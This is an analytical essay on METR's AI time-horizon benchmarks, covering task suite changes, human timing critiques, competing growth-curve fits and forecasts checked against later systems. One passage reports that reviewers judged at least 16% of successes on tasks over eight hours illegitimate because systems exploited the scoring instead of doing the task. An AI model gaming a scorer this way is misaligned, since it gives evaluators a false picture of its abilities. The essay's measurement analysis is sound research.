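METR provided a natural experiment when it revised its suite and retested some of the same AI systems. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* describes what changed. METR added 73 tasks, all from HCAST, removed 15 and altered 53 of the others, so the total rose from 170 to 228. The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more went from 14 to 31. METR then calculated new horizons for 14 of its 33 systems, including these:

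| AI system | Old suite | New suite | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 version | 5.4 minutes | 3.5 minutes | −35% |
| GPT-4, November 2023 version | 8.5 minutes | 3.6 minutes | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 minutes | 60 minutes | +7% |
| o3 | 94 minutes | 121 minutes | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes | +11% |

(METR has since revised the last figure to 293 minutes.)

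On the new tasks, the early models' horizons fell and the later models' rose, so the trend became steeper. From the first GPT-4 to Opus 4.5, the horizon doubled 5.7 times on the old suite and 6.5 times on the new one. The November version of GPT-4 had a horizon about 60% longer than the March version's on the old tasks, but almost the same horizon on the new ones.

METR's fitted doubling times show the same effect, except in the longest trend.

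| Systems released since | Old suite | New suite |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

METR had also changed the software that runs the tests, but this mattered less. With the old software kept in place, changing the tasks lowered GPT-4o's horizon from about 9 minutes to 6 and raised o3's from 94 minutes to 116. The doubling time calculated from those two systems falls from about 101 days to 79, so changing the tasks alone could shorten it by about a fifth. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, which it calls a natural result of adding tasks without rigid selection criteria.

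METR's revised estimates showed much faster progress, mainly because METR had changed the tasks. The systems in the table were no better than before. Some readers took the revision as news about AI, and the essay *METR Time Horizons* called the faster estimates "the most relevant news from the update". That reading is fair for anyone who trusts the new suite more than the old one.

The unchanged doubling time of 196 days is weak evidence that the long trend holds when the tasks change. METR did not retest GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, so it used their old horizons in both trend lines. These models are at the far left of the chart, so they strongly affect the slope. GPT-4 is nearer the middle, so lowering its horizon makes the trend less straight without changing the slope much. METR found that the new points fit a straight line slightly less well.

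The earliest horizons also depend almost entirely on the short SWAA tasks, of which there are still 66. One of the original paper's main authors, writing for METR, says it doesn't matter whether GPT-2's horizon was half a second or three seconds, because the slope is "pretty similar". A straight line from GPT-2 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet would give a doubling time of 173 days with the half-second horizon and 217 days with the three-second one. A fit through all the systems would vary less.

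Forecasts depend more on the period used to fit the trend than on the task suite. A horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, is about five doublings beyond Opus 4.5's horizon of 320 minutes. The trend since 2023 reaches it in February 2028 at the old suite's pace and in September 2027 at the new suite's. On the new suite, the trend since 2019 reaches it in July 2028 and the trend since 2024 in February 2027.

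### Public tasks and the longest tasks

About 15% of the tasks in the revised suite are public, including all five that remain from RE-Bench. AI companies could have trained their systems on the public tasks, so in March 2026 METR recalculated the horizons from the private tasks alone. Most changed by 10% or less, but Claude Opus 4.6's fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes.

Almost all of the drop came from RE-Bench. Opus 4.5 had failed every attempt at one of the benchmark's research problems and succeeded in a quarter to a half of its attempts at three others. Opus 4.6 succeeded in 86% of its attempts at one of these four problems and in every attempt at the other three. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR's simple checks found no sign that Opus 4.6 had memorised them. Opus 4.6 seems unusually good at optimisation problems, which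 are common in RE-Bench. METR suspects the result simply shows how much a few tasks can matter.

The increase in horizon from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 was 1.3 doublings on the full suite, but it would be only about half a doubling on the private tasks if Opus 4.5's horizon stays near 293 minutes on them.

Errors in estimating how long the longest tasks take people also mainly affect the newest systems. METR timed people on only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the rest. By METR's analysis, four out of five such estimates are within a factor of four of the true length. Because of this noise, the longest estimates are more likely to be too high than too low, which lengthens the horizons of systems that can solve those tasks. METR tried to correct for this by adding more noise, measuring how the horizons changed and extrapolating back to what they would be without noise.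 The correction cut Opus 4.6's horizon by 25 to 40% and made little difference to systems before Opus 4.5. METR warns that the true effect could be zero.

Some successes on long tasks may not be genuine. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* describes a METR report from May 2026 in which reviewers checked attempts scored as successes on tasks longer than eight hours. They judged at least 16% of these attempts illegitimate because the system had exploited the scoring instead of doing the task. Correcting for this would also make recent growth look slower, because older systems had few successes on tasks that long.

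### The people METR timed

In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that the data on human completion times are too poor to support any conclusion. The HCAST team recruited 140 people, mostly through METR employees' professional networks. The original suite used 286 successful timings for 97 HCAST tasks, or about three per task. METR paid participants by the hour, so they earned more by working slowly, and only the fastest person on each task received the bonus for speed. Participants knew much less about the tasks than someone doing similar work in a regular job.

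METR did not comment on Witkin's essay, but it agrees with part of the criticism. METR says its task times probably overestimate how long an expert would take, and recommends treating them as the times of a new hire or a freelance contractor. If the overestimate is about the same for every task, it changes the trend's level but not its growth rate.

Witkin denies that the measured human completion times are off by the same factor for every task. Nobody can do a five-second task much faster, but an expert may finish a five-hour task in one hour. Timing more experts would then shorten the measured times for long tasks more than for short ones, and growth would look slower. In METR's note, the main author replies that task lengths span a factor of roughly 10,000, so even an error that grows with task length would not change the doubling time much.

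A factor of 10,000 is 13.3 doublings. If the recorded times were five times too long for the longest tasks and correct for the shortest, 2.3 of those doublings would be spurious, and the doubling time would be roughly 237 days instead of 196. With an eighteenfold error, the largest gap METR found between its contractors and its own programmers, the doubling time would be about 286 days. If Witkin's objection is right, the long trend could therefore be considerably slower, but the horizons would still grow exponentially.

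The recent trend is more vulnerable to this error because the horizon doubled only 6.5 times from GPT-4 to Opus 4.5. If the whole fivefold error built up over that period, the doubling time since 2023 would be about 203 days instead of 131, and the acceleration would disappear. This is a worst case, but METR's Tom Cunningham has raised a similar worry, that systematic errors in the estimated lengths of long tasks could lead METR to misjudge the acceleration in 2025. The bias from counting only successful attempts would work in the opposite direction.

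Witkin also suspects that AI systems had seen many of the tasks in training. He identified 35 of the task families in the original suite and found that 21 of them had public tasks or solutions. METR's comparison with private tasks addresses much of this concern for the revised suite. METR lists both the instructions and the solutions as public for 28 of the 157 HCAST tasks, and leaving out all the public tasks made little difference to most systems' results.

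Other critics pointed out that only 14 tasks in the original suite took people between one and four hours, the range in which the best systems' horizons lay for much of 2025. With seven tasks per doubling, solving one more task lengthens the horizon by about 10%. A company could achieve that by training on similar problems, even unintentionally, since HCAST's documentation describes the topics of its tasks. METR concedes in its note that the number of tasks, which was fine at first, had become a problem, and adds that it makes little sense to care whether a system is 10% or 20% ahead of the previous best.

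### Mathematics, computer use and video

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) used nine existing benchmarks to test whether the trend was specific to METR's software tasks. On science questions and in mathematics and programming contests, the best systems had horizons of 50 to 200 minutes or more, which doubled every two to six months. Horizons for using a computer's screen or a web browser were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew at a similar pace. A factor of 50 is 5.6 doublings, so at four months per doubling these skills were nearly two years behind. The horizon for Tesla's self-driving software doubled only about every 20 months.

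METR found no field in which growth was clearly slower than exponential. The exponential pattern held across fields better than any particular doubling time did. But METR points out that test-makers may prefer fields where they expect progress soon. Many of the human completion times are also educated guesses. For one mathematics contest, a METR researcher who had taken it several times assumed that the longest question takes five times as long as the shortest. The horizons often lie outside the range of task lengths in the benchmark, so they depend on the assumed curve.

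They depend above all on its slope, β, which is the drop in the log-odds of success each time a task's length doubles. When a system gets better at tasks of every length, the effect on its horizon is

doublings gained = gain in log-odds / β

For benchmarks that publish only an overall score, METR assumed a β of 0.6, the average on its own suite. At that value, raising the success rate from 50% to 65% on tasks of a given length roughly doubles the time horizon. If the true β is larger, the same improvement lengthens the horizon by less, so using 0.6 overstates growth. METR found this error when it tried the assumed value on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark with enough detail to estimate β properly.

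For questions about videos, β is very small. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 82% correctly for videos under two minutes and 67% for videos of 30 to 60 minutes. If that decline continued, its success rate would fall below 50% only for videos longer than 1,000 minutes. METR did not count this as a time horizon. A person can skip through a long video to find an answer, and the questions don't get longer with the video, so a video's length is a poor measure of the work involved.

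METR also checked whether long irrelevant stretches of video were hiding a relationship between length and success. It ran GPT-4o mini on 3,000 questions from CG-Bench, which records how much of the video a viewer needs to see to answer each question. The success rate fell by less than one percentage point for each doubling of that length, and the drop could have been due to chance. Similarly, on SWE-Lancer, a collection of freelance programming jobs, OpenAI's o1 did about as well on expensive jobs as on cheap ones.

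METR therefore left out any benchmark on which β was below 0.25 for more than half of the systems. This rule depends only on how success varies with task length, so it does not select for fast or steady growth.

### Ordinary work and a very short doubling time

Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, moved much further from METR's tasks. They started with the US Department of Labor's descriptions of job tasks and kept the text-based ones where GPT-4 estimated that AI could save at least 10% of the time. From these they made 12,078 realistic examples. Experienced workers estimated how long each would take a person and rated the answers of 41 language models. An answer counted as a success if a manager would accept it without edits.

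The models succeeded 60% of the time overall, and longer tasks were only slightly harder. When a task was ten times as long, the log-odds of success fell by 0.27, which lowered the success rate by about 6.6 percentage points. Using METR's data, Mertens and colleagues estimated a drop in log-odds of 1.08, four times as large. They calculated that errors in the workers' time estimates would have to be implausibly large to explain the difference, and think the kind of task may matter more. METR's tasks usually have definite solutions, whereas ordinary office work often has many acceptable answers.

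From the second quarter of 2024 to the third quarter of 2025, the best models' success rate on 90-minute tasks rose from about 60% to 70%. The length of task they could complete at a fixed success rate doubled every 2.7 months. This result and METR's show very different rates of improvement when both are converted into log-odds. In doubling times, it looks like even faster progress than METR's, and Mertens and colleagues call it broadly consistent with METR's quicker estimates.

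| | Drop in log-odds per doubling of length (β) | Doubling time | Gain in log-odds per year | A 50% success rate after one year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mertens and colleagues | 0.08 | 2.7 months | 0.36 | 59% |
| METR, old suite since 2024 | 0.6 | 3.6 months | 2.0 | 88% |

The log-odds of success rose more than five times as fast on METR's tasks as on the labour tasks, although the doubling time on METR's tasks was longer. The labour tasks have a short doubling time because their curve is so flat that a small improvement moves the 50% point a long way. Mertens and colleagues warn that an almost flat curve would produce an extremely short doubling time with virtually no extra automation, and they prefer to measure progress by the change in success rates.

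Their results depended on the standard for success. When only answers better than an average worker's counted as successes, task length doubled faster than at the basic standard, every 1.6 months. But the failure rate took longer to halve, 3.2 to 4.5 years instead of 2.2 to 2.8. For legal work and about half of the other job families, success did not clearly depend on task length, so a doubling time has no clear meaning there.

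By METR's rule, a β of 0.08 is much too small for a time horizon to be meaningful, so the 2.7-month figure hardly supports METR's doubling time. The rise in success rates is better evidence of progress, because it comes from thousands of ordinary tasks and does not depend on converting scores into hours. However, the tasks were self-contained and the researchers had screened them for whether AI was likely to help, so the success rates may not apply to work in general.

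### What resampling the tasks can cover

METR calculates error ranges for its horizons by resampling. A program draws task families at random from the suite, with repeats allowed, then draws tasks within each family and attempts at each task, and recalculates the horizon. It repeats this thousands of times, and the middle 95% of the results is the error range. Until Opus 4.5, this range usually ran from about half the estimate to about twice the estimate.

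The method shows how much a horizon depends on which tasks METR happened to draw from a larger pool of similar ones. METR tests every system on the same tasks, so an unusually easy set tends to raise all the horizons together. Comparisons between systems are therefore more certain than the horizons themselves.

But resampling can't add a kind of task that the suite lacks. The suite's 228 tasks cover programming, machine learning and cybersecurity, so no resample will include a nurse's shift or a salary negotiation. The differences between fields are far larger than the error ranges. In its note, METR puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes, compared with about two hours on the software suite.

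Resampling also can't correct for how METR chooses its tasks. In the same note, METR says that, like most test-makers, it mainly writes tasks that AI systems can't do yet but may manage within one or two years, and accepts that this could introduce a selection bias. This choice could not make the horizons rise if systems stopped improving, but it could make the rise steeper while they are improving, because the suite would be weighted towards the long tasks that the next systems are most likely to solve.

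METR's January revision put the doubling time since 2023 at 131 days, barely inside the old estimate's error range of 129 to 211 days. That range covers how much the estimate might vary with an entirely new set of tasks, but 155 of the 228 tasks in the revised suite were already in the old one. Such a large shift from a partial change suggests that the added tasks differed in kind from the old ones, as METR believes.

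Witkin objects that the error ranges also ignore uncertainty about the human times, which he expects to be enormous. When ErnestScribbler included this uncertainty, the ranges for the horizons widened by only 14%. This answers the part of the objection about having few timings per task, but not the part about recruitment, because resampling people from METR's network can't show how other people would have performed.

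### The 16-hour limit and the newer tests

A suite can measure a system's horizon only if it contains enough longer tasks that the system fails. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) said the revised suite was already nearly saturated. That month METR estimated Opus 4.6's horizon at about 14.5 hours, as Metavert notes, and in March it lowered the estimate to about 12 hours after correcting a statistical mistake. Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) gives the error range for Opus 4.6 as 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of that range is 3.6 doublings above the bottom, which equals about 16 months of progress at the pace measured on the suite since 2023.

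METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart on 8 May 2026 and posted a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Nguyen and Fithian treat Mythos as the final point on that version of the chart. The task suite can still show that later systems exceed its range, but not how quickly they are improving.

The November update by Kinniment and colleagues uses newer tests, and its title describes capabilities as "getting harder to measure". METR added much longer tasks and some that require judgement. Newsroom America describes two of the judgement tasks. In one, AI systems designed new tests of AI, and the METR staff who scored them found none useful. In the other, the systems scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

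Adding long tasks that require judgement can change the slope. If METR adds a day-long task of this kind, the measured time horizon of a system that already fails everything longer than ten minutes will barely change, but those of the newest systems could fall. The choice of what share of the long tasks should require judgement can therefore make recent growth look faster or slower.

Tests with few tasks and a short history are especially sensitive to such choices. Suppose a new test has only eight tasks, and the systems' average result on a log scale doubles three times in nine months. A 16-fold gain on one task would account for half a doubling. If the test-makers replaced that task with one on which the systems had not improved, the doubling time would rise from 3 months to 3.6.

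## Whether the data can tell one growth curve from another

After choosing the tasks, METR still has to choose two curves before it can report a doubling time. The first relates a system's success rate to task length and gives the system's horizon. The second relates those horizons to release dates. Arguments about whether AI progress is exponential are usually about the second curve, whose data points come from the first.

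### Success against task length

In March 2026 Alexander Barry, a statistician who works with METR, tested how much the first choice matters. A few failures on very short tasks make METR's usual curve shallower along its whole length. A shallower curve falls below 80% success at a shorter task length and below 50% at a longer one, so METR's method tends to understate the 80% horizons of recent systems and overstate their 50% horizons. METR (2026) had also noted in January that, because the curve has only two adjustable numbers, better results on a system's hardest tasks can lower its 80% horizon.

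Barry tried eleven alternatives. One gave all systems the same slope, and another capped the chance of success at 99.5%, which left some chance of failing even the easiest tasks. Others used curves with thicker tails, or a Weibull curve from survival analysis, with task failure in place of death. The simplest used no formula and averaged a system's success rate over tasks within a factor of two in length. For Claude Opus 4.6, the longest and shortest 50% horizons from reasonable methods differed by a factor of about 1.5, and the 80% horizons by a factor of 2. The horizons of most other systems changed less because they were further from the end of the task suite.

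He then checked which curves predicted best. For each system and each family of similar tasks, he refitted the curve without that system's attempts at that family, then used it to predict those attempts. The shared slope did best on both his measures of error, a result Nguyen and Fithian later reproduced. METR's original curve, the corrected version, the capped curve and the Weibull curve all did about equally well, so the data give little reason to choose among them.

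Part of the disagreement comes from errors in the recorded task lengths. The next table gives Opus 4.6's 50% horizon before and after Barry's rough correction for those errors.

| Curve | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| METR's usual curve | 12.0 hours | 7.6 hours |
| Success capped at 99.5% | 11.2 hours | 7.1 hours |
| Weibull | 11.2 hours | 6.8 hours |
| Same slope for all systems | 8.4 hours | 7.9 hours |

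The correction is very uncertain, but it brings the four methods much closer together. A factor of 1.5 is also small compared with the error range for Opus 4.6, where the upper bound is more than twelve times the lower bound. At a doubling time of 131 days, that factor amounts to about eleven weeks of progress. The first choice can therefore change the slope at the end of the trend, but not by enough to make exponential growth look like a plateau.

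### Why METR preferred an exponential

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* compared exponential, linear and hyperbolic growth using 12 leading systems. The exponential fit had an R-squared of at least 0.96.

The other two curves fitted poorly for opposite reasons. A straight line from GPT-2's 2 seconds in 2019 to o3's 110 minutes in 2025 would give GPT-3 a horizon of 23 minutes in 2020, but GPT-3 could not do any of METR's longer tasks. A hyperbola puts too much of the growth at the end. The horizon grew 3,300-fold in the 2,253 days between GPT-2 and o3, so the time left before the curve becomes infinite would have to shrink 3,300-fold over the same period. The curve would then become infinite less than a day after o3's release.

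These alternatives were weak, since each has only two adjustable numbers and can take few shapes. METR also considered a double exponential, in which the growth rate itself grows. It includes the ordinary exponential as a special case, so it must fit the data at least as well. METR left it out because, with only 12 systems, a third adjustable number would be more likely to fit noise than to improve the forecast. That is a reasonable argument for the simpler curve, but it doesn't show that the growth rate was constant.

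### A sigmoid with its inflection in the past

In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (February 2026), Ge, Bastani and Bastani fitted a sigmoid to METR's horizons for 15 record-setting systems, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max of November 2025. Their fit put the inflection, the point after which growth slows, at 6 June 2025. The sigmoid's mean squared error was 27, against 340 for METR's exponential.

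These two errors aren't comparable, because the sigmoid fit minimises squared errors in minutes, while METR's exponential fit minimises squared errors in the logarithm of minutes. Suppose a curve puts GPT-2's horizon at 4 seconds and GPT-5's at 117 minutes.

| System | Measured horizon | Curve's value | Squared error in minutes | Squared error in doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2 seconds | 4 seconds | 0.001 | 1 |
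| GPT-5 | 137 minutes | 117 minutes | 400 | 0.05 |

A fit in minutes depends almost entirely on the newest systems, because the GPT-5 error counts about 360,000 times as much as the GPT-2 error. If the errors are measured in doublings instead, the GPT-2 error counts about 20 times as much as the GPT-5 error.

The exponential's average squared error of 340 over 15 systems could come from a single error of 71 minutes on the newest one. A rough refit of the exponential to the same horizons in minutes lowers that average to about 90. The sigmoid still fits better, but it has three adjustable parameters to the exponential's two.

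The sigmoid fits the early systems very badly. A sigmoid reaches half its ceiling at its inflection. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a discussion thread, lists horizons of 92 minutes for o3 and 110 minutes for Grok 4, released on either side of the inflection in April and July 2025, so the ceiling is about 200 minutes. A sigmoid with the published inflection date and a ceiling of 210 minutes has almost exactly the published error, but it puts GPT-4's horizon at about 20 seconds instead of 5 minutes, and GPT-2's at a ten-thousandth of a second.

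Measuring errors in doublings makes statistical sense because METR's error ranges grow at least in proportion to the horizon. The longest horizons are therefore the most uncertain in minutes, yet a fit in minutes gives them the most weight.

Ge and colleagues acknowledge much of this. They call the comparison of errors unfair and note that their models have more adjustable numbers and that they tested every curve on the data used to fit it. They describe continued exponential growth as plausible and offer the plateau as an alternative that also deserves attention. These caveats describe their findings more accurately than their abstract, where they go further and say that the data do not support exponential growth.

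They also write that METR fitted a sigmoid and dismissed it because its inflection point lay far in the future. The later version of METR's paper relies instead on the lack of any sign of slowing.

### One technology on top of another

Ge and colleagues also explain how a series of plateaus could look like an exponential. They divide a system's ability into base skills, which come mainly from training on large amounts of text, and reasoning, which developers began to train for separately with OpenAI's o1. Their formula multiplies the two:

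horizon = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

Base skills and reasoning each follow their own sigmoid over time, and γ₁ and γ₂ set how much each contributes. For systems without reasoning, the second term in the brackets is zero. In the fitted version, base skills reach their inflection point in November 2024 and reasoning in June 2026. The total keeps rising as one technology levels off because the next one is still growing.

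The researchers support this with a theorem about a simpler case, a product of several sigmoids with evenly spaced inflections. The product grows exponentially at first, then more and more slowly as each technology levels off, and finally stops growing. But this simpler case can't reproduce the acceleration that METR's data seem to show in 2024. On a log axis the product becomes a sum, and the logarithm of a sigmoid always rises more and more slowly, so the sum does too. The fitted formula can speed up because its reasoning term switches on partway through and is added to 1, so that factor starts near 1 instead of close to zero.

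This model is compatible with past exponential growth, but it implies that such growth will continue only if new technologies keep arriving. Ge and colleagues leave it to others to judge whether another technology as important as reasoning is coming. METR's paper raises the similar possibility that training systems to take long sequences of actions was a one-time boost, in which case growth would slow once developers had made the easy gains. METR thought it more likely that such training would keep growth above its earlier rate. The horizons can't settle this because both accounts fit them, and the two forecasts nearly coincide until July 2026.

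### Four trajectories with the same past

Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, compared a wider range of curves. He used METR's revised task suite and a model that estimates task difficulty, system ability and the trend in ability together. His measure of ability behaves like the logarithm of the horizon, so a straight line in ability means exponential growth in the horizon. He fitted a straight line, a quadratic whose slope keeps rising, a power law that can curve upward or downward, and an S-curve that levels off.

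All four curves fitted about equally well, but they gave very different dates for when AI systems would complete half of tasks that take a person one month or 125 years. Moss connects the 125-year threshold with forecasts of an AI system that can take over coding. The ranges in brackets are 95% intervals.

| Trajectory of ability | One-month tasks | 125-year tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 (March 2028 to May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 to October 2033) |
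| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 to January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 to January 2033) |
| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 to October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 to March 2032) |
| S-curve | almost never | almost never |

On the straight line, the horizon doubles every 4.3 months, so going from one month to 125 years takes nearly 11 doublings, or almost four years. On the quadratic, the same increase takes about two years. Moss acknowledges that his intervals are too narrow because he treats the human times as exactly known.

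Moss also tried a curve that becomes infinite at a particular date. Bayesian methods like his start with a range of assumed values and use the data to narrow it, but the data hardly changed the range for this date. Quoting the resulting date as a finding from METR's data would therefore be circular, because it would only repeat the starting assumption. Moss's own procedure isn't circular, since the data could have moved the date.

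The four trajectories tie partly because of how Moss scored them. He compared how well they predicted individual results that he left out of the fit. But each system in his model has its own ability, which can lie above or below the trend. The system's many other results largely determine that ability, so the choice of trajectory makes little difference to the predictions. For telling the trajectories apart, the number of data points is closer to the number of systems, a couple of dozen at most, than to the thousands of attempts. A harder test would leave out the newest systems entirely and predict their abilities from the trend.

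A METR researcher replied that the other shapes would probably fit badly if Moss included systems back to GPT-2. He guessed that the straight line and a slightly steeper power law would fit the whole period best. Moss then added the older systems, and the scores were again nearly equal. The early systems produced a visible bend that no single smooth curve followed well, and Moss didn't try a line with a bend in it.

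Even current time horizons are disputed at higher success rates. Tasks of the same length vary greatly in difficulty for AI systems, and Moss calculated that METR's 80% horizons are about ten times too long for a randomly chosen task. Barry, who had built a similar model on earlier data, got 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's. Barry suspects that Moss's horizons are shorter partly because of errors in METR's guesses for tasks that nobody completed under timed conditions. In Moss's exponential model, switching from a typical task to a random one moves the forecast date for one-month tasks at 80% success from February 2029 to October 2030. That is a larger change than switching between the straight line and the quadratic makes at 50%.

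### The AI 2027 curve

The best-known forecast with a faster-than-exponential curve is *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. In the accelerating version of the model behind it, each doubling of the horizon takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes T months, then n doublings take

10T × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months

and this total can never exceed 10T. With a first doubling of four months, the horizon becomes infinite after 40 months.

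In a 2025 critique of this model, the blogger titotal objected that the forecast date hardly depends on how capable AI systems are at the start. The formula does behave this way. With a first doubling of four months, the curve takes 27 months to reach a work year of 2,000 hours from a one-hour horizon, and 33 months from a one-minute horizon. If every doubling took four months, starting from one minute instead of one hour would add almost two years. Titotal also argued that the data gave little support for this particular curve, and that the forecast depended mostly on the assumption of acceleration.

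The forecasters accepted some of the corrections and revised their model, but they continued to defend faster-than-exponential growth. One argument for it also appears in METR's paper. An AI system that could do everything human experts can do, with at least 80% success on tasks of any length, would have an infinite 80% horizon. If such a system ever arrives, the horizon must go from finite to infinite by some date, which is impossible under exponential growth because an exponential curve is finite at every date.

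The argument is sound, but it doesn't establish when the acceleration starts or how quickly the doublings get shorter. METR also notes that an infinite horizon doesn't mean unlimited ability. A system has an infinite horizon if its success rate stays at or above the chosen level however long the task, and a limited improvement could be enough to achieve that. The horizon can become infinite because ability is measured in hours, so an infinite horizon can't be evidence that ability itself will grow explosively.

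The line in *AI 2027*'s published chart was steeper still. According to a commenter in tdo's thread, it reached an 80% horizon of four hours at the end of 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes in February 2025, so the line required four doublings in ten months. GPT-5 reached 25 minutes in August. Opus 4.6 reached about 70 minutes in February 2026, and even the most favourable of Barry's alternative curves would only double that, so the line was clearly too high for 2025. Naam finds a much larger gap between the scenario and AI companies' own work, putting the scenario's 80% horizon at 111 times the one OpenAI measured internally and 114 times Google's.

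### The curves against later systems

Newer systems test the curves more fairly than goodness of fit does, because nobody could use their results to choose the curves. The next table compares four curves with METR's measurements. The last three curves pass through Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon of 60 minutes in February 2025. The sigmoid is the reconstruction with a ceiling of 210 minutes.

| Curve | February 2019 | March 2023 | February 2026 | May 2026 |
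|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid | 0.0001 seconds | 20 seconds | 3.1 hours | 3.3 hours |
| Doubling every 7 months | 3 seconds | 6 minutes | 3.3 hours | 4.4 hours |
| Doubling every 4 months | 0.01 seconds | 1 minute | 8 hours | 13 hours |
| First doubling in 4 months, each later one 10% shorter | 4 seconds | 3 minutes | 10 hours | 22 hours |
| Measured | 2 seconds (GPT-2) | 4 to 5 minutes (GPT-4) | 12 hours (Opus 4.6) | at least 16 hours (Claude Mythos Preview) |

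The sigmoid, which predicts a plateau, and METR's headline trend, an exponential that doubles every seven months, gave nearly the same forecast for February 2026. Both were far too low. Opus 4.6 was almost two doublings above the exponential, or about 13 months ahead of it.

Four-month doublings fit the systems released after February 2025 much better, but they don't fit the earlier ones. METR had already seen this pace among the systems of 2024, so it wasn't chosen with hindsight. An exponential that changed from seven-month to four-month doublings around 2024 fits the whole period reasonably well, and so does the curve whose doublings keep getting shorter. The two roughly agree on everything METR has measured so far, but the first reaches a time horizon of one work year in October 2028 and the second in June 2027.

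METR's November update might help to tell the two curves apart. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, relays a press report that recent systems such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take people about a work week, and that this length doubles every 3.6 months. Steady four-month doublings would have given 38 hours by November 2026, and the accelerating curve would have given 134 hours. A 40-hour work week is much closer to the steady curve's figure. This is only weak evidence against acceleration, because Kinniment and colleagues had changed the tasks again and the best systems in their test were not all released that month.

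In January 2026, when the longest horizon was about five hours, Cotra calculated that the long-run trend would give a little less than 20 hours by the end of the year. Her median guess was 24 hours, to allow for faster recent growth, and she gave only a 20% chance to anything above about 40. Opus 4.6 reached half of her median within weeks, and a year-end horizon of one work week would be near the top of her range. Her forecast, like the seven-month line, was for slower growth than METR later measured.

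### How much the later systems settle

The case against the sigmoid holds under most changes to the method. The low end of Opus 4.6's error range is 5.3 hours, and Barry's noise-corrected estimates from private tasks alone are 5.1 to 5.6 hours for the methods he could apply. All of these are above the sigmoid's ceiling of 3.5 hours. When he counted every task longer than eight hours as an eight-hour task, recent systems' horizons fell by only 10 to 15%.

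The change of task suite is a more serious complication, because Ge and colleagues used horizons from the old one. The revision that METR (2026) published in January lengthened GPT-5's horizon by 55%. Dividing Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon by 1.55 gives 7.7 hours, still more than twice the ceiling. METR had also measured Claude Opus 4.5 on the old suite and found a horizon of 4.8 hours, compared with 2.8 on the sigmoid. That model came out in the same month as GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the last system in the sigmoid's data, and METR added it to the chart in December 2025, before Ge and colleagues published their paper. METR's error ranges are so wide that this one system could not have ruled out the sigmoid, but it would have made such a low ceiling much harder to defend.

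Their two-technology model has held up better. It followed METR's exponential until mid-2026, when its reasoning component was only halfway to its ceiling. If base skills had nearly levelled off by then, the horizon could at most roughly double afterwards. The seven-month line gives a horizon of about 5 hours for July 2026, so the ceiling would be near 11 hours. Mythos exceeded that, though perhaps not by much on the old suite. The ceiling estimate is rough, and new data could raise it without contradicting the idea behind the model.

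The choice of success rate also affects how badly METR's original trend failed. At 80% success, seven-month doublings from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 15 minutes predict 49 minutes for February 2026. Opus 4.6 reached about 70 minutes, only half a doubling above the prediction, but at 50% success it was almost two doublings above. Giving all systems the same slope would automatically remove this disagreement between the two success rates. With that method, Opus 4.6's horizon of 8.4 hours is about 1.3 doublings above the seven-month line.

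None of this rules out a sigmoid with a higher ceiling. If y is the height of a sigmoid and K its ceiling, then

sigmoid = early exponential × (1 − y/K)

At a tenth of its ceiling, a sigmoid is only 10% below the exponential it first followed. It falls to half of that exponential only at the inflection point. Since METR's estimates are often uncertain by a factor of two, the slowdown would be hard to see until about then. A reliable horizon of 16 hours therefore rules out ceilings below 16 hours and makes those just above it unlikely, but barely constrains ceilings beyond about 32 hours. Acceleration is also hard to detect early. After four doublings, the accelerating curve is only about two months ahead of one that doubles steadily every four months.

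All these forecasts and outcomes are measured in METR's time horizon. Results from later systems can therefore show which curve best describes the horizon, but not whether AI ability grew in the same way. Nguyen and Fithian found that, for tasks between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks are hardly more difficult for AI systems. If the same is true of tasks between five and twenty hours, a small gain in ability would have produced the same jump in the horizon from Opus 4.5 to Mythos, and the four-month exponential would still have made the better forecast.

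## Milestones fixed in advance and results outside benchmarks

Milestones can test a forecast as fairly as later AI systems do if someone names them before any machine reaches them. A person who lists "fold laundry" while no robot can do it doesn't know when one will, so they can't choose that milestone because its date fits a curve.

Fixing milestones in advance doesn't prevent circularity if people later forget the ones that nobody reached. In 2016, AI researchers expected AI to play poker well enough to win the World Series within about four years, and it did. They expected AI to beat the best human players of the video game Angry Birds at about the same time, but seven years later it had not. Admirers could accurately quote only the poker forecast, and critics only the Angry Birds one, but either group would be choosing its evidence after seeing the results.

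### The surveys of AI researchers

Those forecasts come from *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, for which Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) surveyed 352 researchers with papers at two leading machine learning conferences. They asked when each of 32 tasks would be feasible, meaning that one of the best-funded laboratories could do it within a year if it chose to. Levermore (2023), a researcher at Rethink Priorities, later graded the whole list and judged that AI had reached 10 of the 32 by February 2023. The blogger Scott Alexander also graded all 32 in *Through a Glass Darkly*, and counted the same ten plus the school essay.

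The table groups the tasks by the date at which the combined forecasts gave a 50% chance, and uses Levermore's grades.

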